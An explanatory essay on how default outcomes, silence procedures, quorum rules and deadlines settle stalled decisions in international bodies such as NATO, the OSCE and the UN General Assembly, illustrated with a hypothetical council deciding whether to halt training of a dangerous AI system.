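# Deadlines, silence procedures and quorum rules that settle stalled international decisions

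## What happens when an international body fails to decide

International organizations are standing bodies that states set up by treaty to act together on matters such as trade, security or nuclear energy. Each has rules on whose agreement a decision needs and how much. The same rules determine what happens when members do not agree. A text may take effect because nobody objected, sanctions may expire, an inspection may go ahead, or nothing may change. The default outcome is the result the rules produce when a body takes no decision. A body is in deadlock when no option gets the support the rules require.

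In a hypothetical case, a group of states has agreed to stop the training of any AI system that crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability, and a council of 21 members rules on each suspected crossing. A halt finding, the council's formal decision that a system has crossed the threshold, needs 14 votes within 30 days. On the thirtieth day, eleven members support the finding, five oppose it, three will not commit and two are absent. The deadline passes without the council choosing to stop the training or to allow it, but the next morning the developer's computers will still be either running or not running.

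Which of the two happens depends on the agreement. If the text doesn't address the point, the developer will presumably carry on. If it imposed a provisional halt, a temporary stop to training while the finding is undecided, the outcome depends on whether that halt ended with the thirty days or lasts until the council lifts it. Some treaties deliberately make a failure to decide change the status quo. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand an inspection of another member's territory at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it.

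No general law determines what happens when an international body fails to decide. As von Bernstorff points out in *Procedures of Decision-Making and the Role of Law in International Organizations*, international organizations have no common body of procedural law. Each follows its own founding treaty and rules of procedure, so the default has to be looked up for each body, and the treaties are often vague about which organ may do what.

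### Ways of deciding, and of not saying yes

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it, so any member can block it. Consensus demands less, because a proposal is adopted without a vote if no member formally objects. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) reports that a decision has consensus at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A delegate who stays silent therefore does not block the decision. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) reproduces a definition from the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, which accepts that some delegations may have reservations about the substance of a proposal without blocking it.

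Consensus means different things in different bodies. Gould found that the International Renewable Energy Agency's statute allows consensus even if one or two members object. At the International Monetary Fund, where larger contributors have more votes, the chair sums up "the sense of the meeting", a position whose supporters have enough votes to win if anyone called for a count. In the UN General Assembly, an abstention can be enough to end consensus. Lockwood Payton cites a resolution on a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency that went to a vote and passed by 146 to none, with five recorded abstentions, including those of Cuba and Iraq.

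When members vote, a simple majority is more than half and a qualified majority is any higher threshold, commonly two-thirds. Some bodies weight votes, usually by each member's financial contribution or population. A veto lets a single member block a proposal that otherwise has enough votes to pass. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto, and so does every member of a body that requires unanimity.

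A member that does not want to say yes can vote against, abstain (attend but vote neither way), stay away, or keep silent, which under some rules amounts to consent. The effect of each choice depends on what the rules count. In the invented council, eleven of the 21 members vote for a finding, five vote against, three abstain and two are absent. If the finding needs two-thirds of all members, it fails three votes short of the required fourteen, and the abstentions and absences have the same effect as five more votes against. If it needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is the General Assembly's formula for important questions, the same votes pass it by eleven out of sixteen, or 69 per cent, and the developer must stop. But if a valid decision also requires 17 members in the room (a quorum), three of the opponents can walk out, leaving 16, and prevent a vote that they were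 about to lose.

### How common consensus is

For her dataset, Lockwood Payton found reliable information on the original charter rules of 186 organizations founded after 1943. Unanimity was the only rule in 68 of them. Another 18 provided for both consensus and a formal vote, and all of these except the European Union required states to try consensus first. Charters understate how often organizations decide by consensus. The UN Charter does not mention consensus, yet the General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote.

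In a working draft covering 219 organizations, Gould counted consensus separately from unanimity and found that over 40 per cent used consensus as of 2012. The share was 27.2 per cent among organizations founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60 per cent among those founded between 1990 and 2012. Peace and security organizations used consensus most (64 per cent) and banks least. Blake and Payton's later dataset of 266 organizations, described in *Balancing design objectives* (2015), puts unanimity and consensus in one category. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues 2021) reports that this category holds 35 per cent of the organizations in the dataset, compared with 44 per cent for majority voting and 18 per cent for weighted votes. The two sets of percentages come from different samples and definitions, so they can't be combined to show a trend, and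 only Gould's figures bear on the rise of consensus separately from unanimity.

Why states want consensus is less certain. Lockwood Payton argues that those who expect to lose a vote press for it, whether they are weak states in a body with weighted votes or powerful ones in a body where each state has one vote. Her data offer some support for this, as 78 per cent of the organizations with both procedures had a major power among their founders, against 59 per cent of the other organizations that vote. With only 18 cases, however, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Gould emphasizes secrecy. Consensus leaves no public tally, which should appeal most to governments that must face voters. She finds more consensus where the founding members were more democratic, though the link is weak once she includes all her controls. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy,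 Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies is related to institutional design only in general-purpose organizations. If that holds for voting rules in particular, Gould's explanation would apply only to those organizations.

### Why bodies stall

Voting rules account for some of the failure to decide. Sommerer and colleagues counted the decisions of 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011, comparing each organization with its own past record, and found that a shift towards majority voting led to more decisions in the long run. They concede that a body may issue more decisions merely to look busy. Scharpf had earlier compared German federalism with the European Community in *The Joint-Decision Trap*. He argued that where governments take part directly in central decisions and in effect must all agree, the results will be systematically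 worse than they could be, unless the participants try to solve the problem instead of bargaining over it.

Still, a demanding rule only gives members the means to block a decision, and sometimes they block because they really disagree. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began in the 1970s, the few states able to mine the deep seabed wanted a different regime for it from the one sought by the developing countries that formed the majority, and no procedure could have resolved that disagreement.

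Members might equally disagree about the evidence for a halt finding, and a strict voting rule can then make a bad proposal more likely to pass. The World Economic Forum (2015), discussing a possible Greek exit from the euro, noted that under consensus a member cannot express doubts about a proposal without blocking it. The argument draws on a 1998 model of juries by the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer. A juror under a unanimity rule reasons that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have presumably seen something that she has not, so she votes to convict despite her own doubts. When enough jurors reason like this, a jury that needs unanimity is more likely to convict an innocent defendant than one that decides by majority. Diplomats, unlike the jurors in the basic model, talk to one another before they vote,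 which ought to weaken the effect.

A more mundane cause of delay is that delegates mostly act on instructions from a ministry at home. That ministry may have to consult other ministries and, on a technical question, may first have to find someone who understands it. If no answer has come by the deadline, a careful delegate asks for more time or abstains. The three uncommitted members of the invented council may not have a view.

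Governments may also have a position that they want to hide. Gould suggests that decisions without a recorded vote make it easier for politicians to deflect responsibility for policies that their public dislikes. Deadlock is safer still, because a minister who votes to halt a training run must face the company that loses its investment, and one who votes against a halt must answer for whatever the system later does.

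Some members prefer the default outcome and only have to wait for it. Gould recounts that at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, some states proposed consensus because they believed it would let them veto controls on emissions. Supporters of controls saw this and pushed for majority rule. A state that prefers the default will seldom admit to stalling. It will ask for another expert report, and other delegations cannot tell it apart from a state that is still waiting for a reply from its capital.

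When a body stalls, its business also moves elsewhere. Von Bernstorff describes assemblies of the full membership where poor countries hold a majority but the money is in the hands of rich ones. These assemblies pass little and lose control over what the organization does.

### What the rules must fix

To work out the default in a given body one has to know who must act, by when, and how many must take part.

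Usually the supporters of a measure have to collect votes for it, but some procedures require its opponents to act instead. Under a silence procedure, a draft is adopted unless at least one member objects by the deadline. Under a reverse vote, a proposal stands unless enough members vote to reject it.

A deadline matters because without one a proposal just stays on the agenda, and the body never quite fails to decide. Members of the Law of the Sea conference agreed in 1974 not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Lockwood Payton explains that they therefore had to decide everything twice, first by a two-thirds majority that the search for consensus had failed, and then on the text. But Polat, in *Constitutions of international organisations*, a study of more than 110 organizations, observes that limits on discussion speed up decisions but can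 lower their quality and legitimacy, because members have less chance to exchange and contest information. This is a serious drawback for a council that has to judge disputed test results.

The question of how many must take part covers both the quorum and the base of the count, which is the total against which votes are measured. In the hypothetical council, the base determined whether there was a halt.

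The default that follows from all this belongs to one of six kinds.

| Default outcome | What happens if the body takes no decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | The proposal takes effect | A NATO draft under a silence procedure, if no ally objects by the deadline |
| Rejected | The proposal falls | A UN Security Council draft resolution that gets fewer than nine of the fifteen votes |
| Lapses | An existing measure ends on a set date | A UN peacekeeping mandate that the Security Council does not renew |
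| Restored | A suspended measure returns | The UN sanctions on Iran suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Passed to another body | A different organ may take up the question | A threat to peace that the General Assembly takes up after a Security Council veto, under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution |
| Unstated | The rules attach no consequence | The deadline of 1 January 2005 for the WTO's Doha Round of trade talks |

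The last row is the easiest to misjudge, because a default applies even when none is stated. After the Doha negotiators missed their deadline, the talks continued, and nobody could identify the day on which they had failed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) explained that when no rule combines participants' choices into a joint result, each acts independently, and physical circumstances determine the combined effect. She assumed a legal system in which people may do whatever no rule forbids, and contrasted it with systems that presume most things forbidden unless a rule permits them. The developer in the invented case may continue training under the first presumption but must wait under the second. If the agreement does not specify which presumption applies, the developer and the states that wanted a halt will each choose the one that suits them.

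## How the default outcome changes who can block

In a body of n members where a decision needs q votes, any n − q + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes, because that leaves at most q − 1 in favour. The imagined council of 21 needs 14 votes for a halt finding, so its blocking minority is 21 − 14 + 1, or eight. The eight need not vote against the finding or share a reason.

A reverse vote gives the same power to the other side. If the halt stands unless 14 members vote to reject it, any eight members can keep it in force by withholding their votes. Similarly, rulings in WTO trade disputes stand unless the members reject them by consensus.

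How much this reversal matters depends on the threshold. Suppose that every member votes for or against. With 14 or more votes in favour, the halt takes effect under both rules, and with seven or fewer it fails under both. Anywhere from eight to 13, the ordinary vote produces no halt and the reverse vote produces one, so the default decides the result in six of the 22 possible splits. At a threshold of 11, a bare majority, it decides none of them. If the rule is unanimity it decides 20, which is every split except the two in which all the members agree. (For any threshold above half, the number is 2q − n − 1.)

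Governments tend to ask for unanimity because it protects them from decisions they dislike, but only if they can accept the default outcome. Where unanimity is the only rule, the default applies whenever even one member disagrees with the rest.

### The same members under four rules

Real councils also have members who do not take a side. Suppose nine of the 21 favour a halt, seven oppose it and five stay silent.

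| Rule | Result | What the five silent members could change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 votes needed to halt | No halt | All five would have to join the nine supporters, which makes exactly 14 |
| 14 votes needed to reject a halt | Halt | Nothing, because the seven opponents would have only 12 votes even with all five |
| Silence procedure on a draft halt | No halt | Nothing, because one objection is enough and there are seven |
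| Simple majority of those voting | Halt, by 9 to 7 | Three votes against would defeat it, by 10 to 9 |

The council members hold the same opinions in the first and second rows, but the rules treat silence differently. When a halt needs 14 of 21 votes, each silent member helps the opponents, but when a rejection needs 14, each helps the supporters. Under a simple majority of those voting, the five silent members don't affect the result, provided that enough members attend for a quorum.

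Under the silence procedure, the five formally consent, but their consent has no effect once anyone else objects. A single objection would defeat a halt even if 20 other members wanted it. Who can block also depends on which text the chair circulates. If the draft reads "training may continue", any of the nine supporters of a halt can block it by breaking silence. The council has then adopted neither text, and the developer's existing obligations under the agreement continue.

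This arithmetic assumes that members take the same position whatever the rule, but they may not. A government that stays silent when silence means no halt might speak up when silence would stop a large investment in its own territory. Another might vote for a halt it does not want because it knows that eight others will block the measure. Gould suggests that governments like to avoid responsibility for unpopular decisions. This could also affect their positions, since a reverse vote requires opponents of a halt to put their names to a rejection.

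### What a proposer gains from a bad fallback

So far the proposal has been fixed, but someone has to draft it, and a skilful drafter first works out what the members will get if they refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with American school finance in mind. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and local voters accept or reject it in a referendum. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the superintendent cannot change. The superintendent wants the largest budget possible, knows every voter's preferences and faces no rival proposal. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level.

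The superintendent therefore looks for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. The median voter is the one in the middle, with as many voters wanting a larger budget as wanting a smaller one. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that voters approve and can increase it, because refusing would then leave voters worse off.

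For example, the council can order a halt of up to 100 days by simple majority, and its median member wants 50. Assume that members dislike a halt that is too long exactly as much as one that is too short by the same number of days. If the council does not decide, training resumes after a provisional halt of 20 days. That is 30 days less than the median member wants, so this member will accept a halt up to 30 days longer than their ideal, and a chair who favours the longest possible halt can get 80 days. If the provisional halt lasted 50 days, the chair could get only 50, because the median member would already have their ideal. With no provisional halt, the chair could get 100. The limit is 2m − r, where m is the median member's ideal and r is the length of the provisional halt, so each day taken off the provisional halt adds a day to the halt that the chair can get.

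A chair who sides with the developer has an easier task, because the chair can get the best available result, the 20 days, by proposing nothing.

A higher threshold weakens the proposer, but it also makes the fallback harder to change. Suppose the members' ideal halts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 days in steps of five, so the median is still 50. If a halt now needs 14 votes, the chair must win over the member whose ideal is 35 days, since only 13 members want more than that. With a fallback of 20 days, this member accepts at most 50, and the chair's maximum drops from 80 days to 50. If the fallback lies anywhere from 35 to 65 days, no change can find 14 votes, and the council keeps the fallback that the drafters of the agreement chose.

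Romer and Rosenthal concluded that requiring voters' consent to all spending may be a poor way to control it. Most voters may be better off when officials can levy some tax without asking, because voters can then refuse a proposal without closing the schools. A bill before the US Congress to review federal programmes from a zero base at least every five years raised the same problem. It was meant to get rid of outdated programmes, but the threat of a zero budget could help an agency get more money for a programme that most legislators would not allow to disappear.

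The 1978 paper proposed a test of the model but did not yet have the results. School districts in Oregon could levy a certain amount each year without a vote, and this amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending. Districts with similar needs therefore had very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to their current budgets, and many had a fallback of zero. If the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more, other things being equal, whereas under ordinary political competition the fallback should make no difference.

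The model relies on several assumptions that an international council may not meet. Its exact numbers depend on symmetric losses, which Romer and Rosenthal did not assume. A member that minds a long halt more than a short one will refuse well before 80 days. The voter whose consent limits the proposer is also not always the median voter. In their example of three voters deciding on a new bridge, the limiting voter changes four times as the old bridge gets better.

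Romer and Rosenthal's model also assumes that all the options fit on one scale, such as the length of a halt. Members may also disagree about a halt's scope, the tests for lifting it and who pays for the inspectors, and a member that loses on one point can ask for something on another. The model leaves out such bargains, along with uncertainty about how people will vote.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the chair can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In most international bodies, any delegation can move an amendment. If the chair proposes 80 days, someone else can propose 60, a third member 55, and the result drifts back towards the 50 days the median member wants. A chair can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer only where the rules limit amendments or the text arrives too late for anyone to write another. Even then, members may doubt that the offer is final. If the council votes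 down 80 days on Monday, the chair may well propose 60 on Tuesday, and members who expect this will vote no on Monday.

### Deadlines and last-minute agreements

A deadline can turn a proposal into an ultimatum because it leaves no time for a better one. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, tested how much this affects the bargain. Two players divided 25 tokens worth five US cents each. The proposer made an offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer could either raise it by at least one token or end the game, leaving both with nothing.

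If both players care only about money, a responder who faces no deadline should in theory end up with 24 of the 25 tokens. The responder can keep refusing, because another small concession is always better for the proposer than getting nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, which the responder should accept. The deadline should therefore move 23 tokens from the responder to the proposer.

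The experiment had 96 participants, mostly students in the Boston area, who each played 25 games with a new pairing every time. Responders accepted 13.3 tokens on average without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. Theory predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift was fewer than three tokens, and people stayed close to an equal split.

Deadlines also made failure more common. Without one, 38 of 300 games (13 per cent) ended with nothing for either player. The rate was about 20 per cent with a three-minute deadline and 22 per cent with a one-minute deadline, based on the numbers of agreements that Gneezy and colleagues report. Some proposers would rather get nothing than improve an offer they thought fair. When a responder refused 13 tokens in the version without a deadline, the proposer ended the game about one time in five, although another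 token would have cost only five cents.

The proposer did much better with a second responder available if talks with the first failed. Under a three-minute deadline, having the second responder lowered the average accepted offer to 8.5 tokens, and to 7.1 in the last five games, when the players had experience. Something similar could happen among the five silent members of the council. If a halt needs 14 votes, the nine supporters need all five, and each of the five can hold out for a concession. If it needs 11, the supporters need only two of the five and can approach the others if one asks for too much.

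Agreements also bunch near the end of the available time. Alvin Roth, one of Gneezy's two co-authors, had studied this in experiments with Murnighan and Schoumaker, published in 1988. Gneezy and colleagues conclude from that work that changes in the bargaining conditions affect the bunching far less than they affect other features of the outcome. They also find it outside the laboratory, where unions and employers tend to settle just before a contract expires. In one sample of American civil lawsuits, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

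Economists have several explanations for why negotiators wait until the deadline to agree. Whoever speaks last can make the ultimatum. A party in a strong position may delay to show that it can withstand the wait. In a 1993 model by Fershtman and Seidmann, negotiators who have refused an offer cannot later accept a worse one, and this alone can delay agreement until the deadline. Ministers who have publicly rejected a compromise probably face a similar constraint, since they then need a better one to take home.

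In the experiments, however, both players got nothing if time ran out, whereas a council's default seldom hurts everyone equally. If the default after thirty days is no halt, the seven opponents can get what they want by waiting. They have no reason to make a concession at any point, and the deadline puts pressure only on the nine supporters. If the default is a halt, the pressure falls on the opponents instead. A shorter deadline will not prevent this kind of stalling, because the side that prefers the default gets it sooner. A default that both sides dislike might help, such as a halt on the disputed training run combined with permission for the developer to continue its other work. But somebody has to find one, and both sides have every reason to exaggerate how much they dislike a proposed default.

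### How far the experiments apply to states

The students played for $1.25 a game against strangers they could not see. States negotiate with the same partners for decades, so a government may carry out a threat today to help itself in the next negotiation. This could make states more willing than the students to walk away with nothing. States may also care less about an equal split when they are deciding whether to halt a training run, because there is no obvious halfway point between stopping it and allowing it.

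Delegates also cannot usually concede in the last seconds. If the new position has to come from a ministry, the final rush will take hours or days, and a delegation in an awkward time zone may miss it. Lawyers who settle a case on the morning of the trial also need their client's permission, so the court figures are probably the better guide. But those figures record only when the parties settled, and some cases might have settled later without a trial date.

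The deadlines in the experiment were also absolute, since the computer ended the game at three minutes. Diplomats can extend a deadline, or stop the clock in the conference room and keep talking, and delegates who have seen this happen will take the next deadline less seriously. The bunching of agreements is therefore a fair prediction for a council whose deadline is binding and whose members all lose something when it passes, but the laboratory results are a weak guide to other councils.

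Whether an extension is a good idea depends on why talks have stopped. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models two parties who must reach a joint decision and are harmed by delay. That harm can improve the decision by making the parties more willing to share what they know. But a deadline may lead them to stop making concessions until just before it expires, and then extending it only makes them worse off. It may also lead them to stop conceding for good, and then more time helps. When the parties' initial conflict is neither very mild nor very severe, the best deadline is finite. A chair who sees no movement on day 20 will find it hard to tell whether the parties have stopped conceding temporarily or for good. The model, like the experiment, also covers only cases where delay harms both parties.

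### Defaults that make the better-informed side talk

If only one side suffers from delay, that side has the stronger reason to share information, so it matters which side has information worth sharing. Contract lawyers have studied this problem. When a contract leaves a gap, a court fills it with a default rule, and the traditional advice was to choose the term that most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the lawyer Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party would not want, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to bargain for a different one.

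Their best-known example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers making a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have been expected to foresee them. Under that rule, a customer who would lose an unusual amount from a delay has to say so before the goods leave. The carrier can then take more care or charge more. If the carrier were liable for everything, the customer could keep quiet and the carrier would not know which parcels were urgent.

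The developer of an AI system will normally know more about it than the council does. When a halt needs 14 votes, the developer benefits if the five silent members stay unsure, and a confusing test report keeps them unsure as well as a reassuring one does. If the halt stands until members vote to lift it, the developer has to persuade them, most obviously by showing them its evidence.

The number of votes needed to lift the halt then matters. If it is 14, the developer's seven allies need all five silent members and two of the supporters. A developer that thinks this hopeless has little reason to disclose anything. If it is 11, the allies need only four of the silent members, and good test results might win them over. A penalty default works best when it is unpleasant for the informed party but possible to escape.

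The informed party may still prefer to keep quiet. A mill owner who admits that a delay would be ruinous may have to pay more for shipping, and might rather pay the ordinary price and risk the delay. A developer might accept a halt on one system rather than reveal its training methods to competitors or a second, more worrying capability to the council. So the council cannot treat silence as proof of danger, even though a developer with bad results has the most to gain from staying silent.

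Disclosure is also useful only if the council can check it. A developer that chooses which tests to hand over can leave out the unfavorable ones. If nobody has run the relevant test yet, an honest developer has nothing to disclose and bears the losses from the halt while it waits. A government that supports the halt already gets what it wants by default, so it does not need to reveal that the developer competes with its own companies or that it has intelligence suggesting the system is harmless.

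## Silence procedures at NATO, the OSCE, the UN and the EU

In the imagined council, a silence procedure could not produce a halt because seven members were ready to object. Real chairs seldom circulate a draft in that situation. They consult first, and set a deadline when they expect no objection or suspect that a doubtful government would rather stay silent than object in writing.

### NATO and the ally that would rather not vote

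The North Atlantic Treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member but does not specify how allies should make other decisions. NATO (2023) says that its members have made all decisions by consensus since 1949, without voting, at every committee level. The silence procedure developed by custom within that practice.

*NATO Decisionmaking* (Michel, 2003) describes NATO's silence procedure. The Secretary General, the alliance's International Staff or an individual ally proposes a text, and the allies discuss it, often in several committees and in their capitals. If some representatives still lack a final position from their capitals when they meet, the chair can circulate the draft with a deadline for objections. The Secretary General does this in the North Atlantic Council, the allies' main decision-making body, and the committee chair does it in lower committees. An ally that objects,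 or "breaks silence", must notify the staff in writing before the deadline, and the draft then normally goes back to the committee for more work. NATO does not publish the names of allies that break silence, although governments sometimes leak them.

Gallis (2003) points out in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a briefing for the US Congress, that NATO does not seek unanimity, so an ally with doubts can let a measure pass without saying that it is in favour. Allies cannot formally abstain, so a government that wants to stay neutral must either block the measure by letter or approve it by staying silent.

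In 1999, NATO prepared to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council, because Russia had signalled that it would veto one. Polls found about 95 per cent of the Greek public against the intervention, but the Greek government did not break silence on the decisions that authorized force. It kept its own forces out of the combat missions. Michel argues that if the ambassadors had been obliged to raise their hands, pressure at home might have forced Greece to vote no, and one or two other reluctant allies might have followed.

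The argument is plausible, though nobody can test what Greece would have done in a vote. Greece could have stayed out of combat whether it voted yes or kept silent, because approving a NATO operation never firmly obliges an ally to take part. Silence let the government avoid a recorded yes. Greek voters could still work out that it had let the campaign go ahead, because any ally could have stopped it.

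### The dispute over Turkey in 2003

In 2003, Belgium, France and Germany broke silence at NATO by objecting in writing to planning for the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. The US ambassador to NATO had suggested in late January, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, that the alliance's military staff start this planning. The three countries, joined at first by Luxembourg, resisted because they feared it would signal that NATO accepted the "logic of war" while they were arguing against it at the UN.

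On 10 February, Turkey formally asked for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which covers threats to an ally's security. When its ambassador asked the council to order the plans, Belgium, France and Germany objected again. Secretary General George Robertson circulated a formal decision sheet, and all three broke silence. Michel gives this sequence, but Gallis, who interviewed officials in the following weeks, says the three broke silence over the earlier American request, before Turkey made its own.

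The block ended on 16 February, six days after Turkey's request and more than two weeks after the American suggestion. The allies had moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had withdrawn from NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany dropped its objection, and Belgium, now isolated, did too. The committee ordered the plans that day and on 19 February authorized the help, including surveillance aircraft and missile defences.

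Gallis infers that the procedure works better when only one government has doubts. Under the rules, one objection blocks a draft as effectively as three, but a lone objector takes all the blame. Belgium's conduct fits this inference, since it had the same power to block in the committee as in the council but used it only when other governments were also objecting. But Michel mentions that Belgium and Germany gave way for "a variety of reasons", so isolation may not have been decisive.

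The allies can no longer use that route. France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and NATO dissolved the committee in 2010, as Michel notes in a later memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024). If one member blocks the council today, the others have to persuade that member or act outside NATO.

One remedy Michel discussed in 2003 was a "threatened Ally" rule, under which the council would automatically approve an ally's request for defence plans unless all the other allies agreed to refuse it. NATO then had 19 members, so Belgium, France and Germany could have stopped Turkey's request only if the 15 other allies had agreed, and the United States alone could have prevented that. The council would still have needed consensus to carry out any of the plans. Michel acknowledged that some allies might worry about provocative requests, but he knew of no case in which an ally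 had made a frivolous one.

Any such reform is difficult because allies can change the consensus rule only by consensus. In May 2003 the US Senate recommended that the president raise the rule with the allies, but the rule stayed in place. The allies have since made the 2003 problem less likely to recur by planning in advance. In 2023 they agreed on defence plans for NATO's northern, eastern and southern regions, so a threatened member should need to ask for planning to begin less often.

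The allies may have a plan and still not agree to use it. In the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* (2024), three former American and British officials, Eric Edelman, David Manning and Franklin Miller, imagine Russian irregulars seizing a city in an allied country while one leader close to Moscow refuses to invoke the mutual defence clause. The other allies could still fight, but without NATO's command arrangements. The three want the allies to introduce majority voting for such emergencies. Michel had considered majority voting in 2003 and thought it had little chance, because any workable formula would have to allow, at least in theory, for the United States to be outvoted, which he expected Congress to find intolerable.

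### The OSCE's written rules

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states that includes both Russia and the United States, codified its silence procedure in its 2006 Rules of Procedure. The chair can suggest the procedure only during a meeting and must state exactly when the silence period will end. If any representative objects at that meeting, the period does not begin. Otherwise the secretariat issues an interim text, and a state can break silence by sending the chair a written objection or amendment.

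A state therefore has two chances to block a decision, first by refusing the procedure and then by objecting to the text. Under the provision on amendments, a government that replies "yes, if you change the fourth paragraph" has broken silence, and the chair must immediately inform the other states that the decision has failed. The chair cannot treat the reply as approval and settle the paragraph later.

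If the period ends without an objection or amendment, the decision dates from that moment, although the secretariat issues the final text only after the next meeting. States can attach interpretative statements and formal reservations to the decision, so a government with doubts can let it through and put its reasons on record. Greece did not want to do this in 1999.

### The General Assembly without a vote

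Any member of the UN General Assembly can normally call for a vote on a draft. Members lost that option when the pandemic stopped the Assembly's meetings in March 2020. The United Nations' *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020), decision 74/544 of 27 March, let the Assembly's president circulate drafts to all 193 members under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours whenever he thought a full meeting impracticable. He had to consult the General Committee, a steering group, but did not need its consent.

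Under the United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), delegations that objected to a draft had to email a letter or diplomatic note to the president before the deadline. The president would then inform all members that the silence had been broken, and could send the draft back to its sponsors for more talks. A revised draft started a new round. According to the guidance, no vote was "technically possible". Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) quotes the president's chief of staff as saying that her office was exploring whether to create a voting procedure, and that members might disagree about the need for one.

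The arrangement was due to expire at the end of May unless members extended it by the same silence procedure, so a single objection could have left the Assembly unable to decide anything until it could meet. Nobody objected, and the extension passed on 15 May.

By then, the United Nations' *Amid COVID-19 Pandemic, General Assembly, in Silence Procedure, Adopts 7 Resolutions* (2020) reports, the Assembly had adopted seven resolutions and 13 decisions. Ten of the decisions postponed or cancelled meetings. The resolutions included two calls for cooperation against the pandemic, which members could readily agree on. A competing Russian draft failed after other members objected.

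In June 2020 the General Assembly's president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande of Nigeria, tried to restore voting by circulating a draft that would have let members vote remotely on matters other than elections while they could not meet. On 19 June he wrote to the members that silence had been broken, without naming the state responsible. In November, when delegates were back in the hall, Liechtenstein introduced a broader proposal for remote voting on behalf of 43 sponsors. It passed by 123 votes to 19, with 29 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure* (2020).

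At least one government used the silence procedure to block the June draft, and so kept the procedure in place. The draft would probably have passed if members had been able to vote on it. The two proposals differed, and nobody counted supporters in June, but the November proposal won by more than six to one.

The United Nations' *26th plenary meeting* (2020), the official record of the November debate, contains another example of how the choice of procedure can create a veto. Cuba proposed that the Assembly use remote voting only if the General Committee recommended it. Liechtenstein's ambassador replied that in a crisis the committee would also be unable to meet and vote on a recommendation, so each of its members would have a veto over whether the whole Assembly could vote. Members rejected the amendment by 86 votes to 33, with 42 abstentions.

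India opposed remote voting and defended the silence procedure as a "great leveller" that gave every country the same power regardless of size. Its delegate said that "a veto for all is a veto for none". This can be true in practice if every government fears retaliation for using its veto. The number of texts that passed in 2020 suggests that most members did hold back, although the delegate's claim was not true of the June draft.

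### A late change to the anniversary declaration

India's delegate cited the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary as a success of the silence procedure. Members agreed on it after two objections and several extensions. The ambassadors of Qatar and Sweden, who led the negotiations, circulated the final draft on 17 June 2020 with a deadline two days later. The Indian news site The Wire (2020) reported that the phrase "shared vision for a common future" appeared in this draft but in none of the earlier ones. Several governments associated the phrase with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and complained that they had never had a chance to negotiate it.

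After several extensions, Britain broke silence on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. They wanted to replace the disputed phrase with "a better future as envisaged in the preamble of the UN Charter". China answered that members had already accepted the original phrase in the 2019 resolution that planned the anniversary. UNA-UK's *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution* (2020), from a British association that supports the UN, added that the phrase had been common in UN documents for decades and that British ministers had used it.

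In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the six faced a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The approaching anniversary on 26 June made refusal embarrassing, but they could expect an objection to lead to another draft, and it did. On 25 June Muhammad-Bande proposed "the common future of present and coming generations", which satisfied both sides.

The declaration still missed the anniversary. A European diplomat told The Hindu (*UN declaration delayed over climate text*, 2020) that the United States had broken silence again on 26 June, this time over a reference to the Paris Agreement. UNA-UK understood that the silence had held and that one point merely needed clarification. Either way, the negotiators had to go back to the text. The draft had called for action on emissions "in line with the Paris Agreement". Muhammad-Bande's letter of 3 July 2020 changed this to "in line with applicable State commitments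 to the Paris Agreement", to meet the concern of "one Member State". The United States had given notice in 2019 that it was leaving the agreement, so the word "applicable" presumably let it accept the sentence without accepting any commitment.

The new deadline was 6 July 2020. In a letter that day, Muhammad-Bande extended it by a day to give members more time to consult, and on 7 July he announced consensus, as reported by IISD (2020), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Agreement came 20 days after a draft that was supposed to be final.

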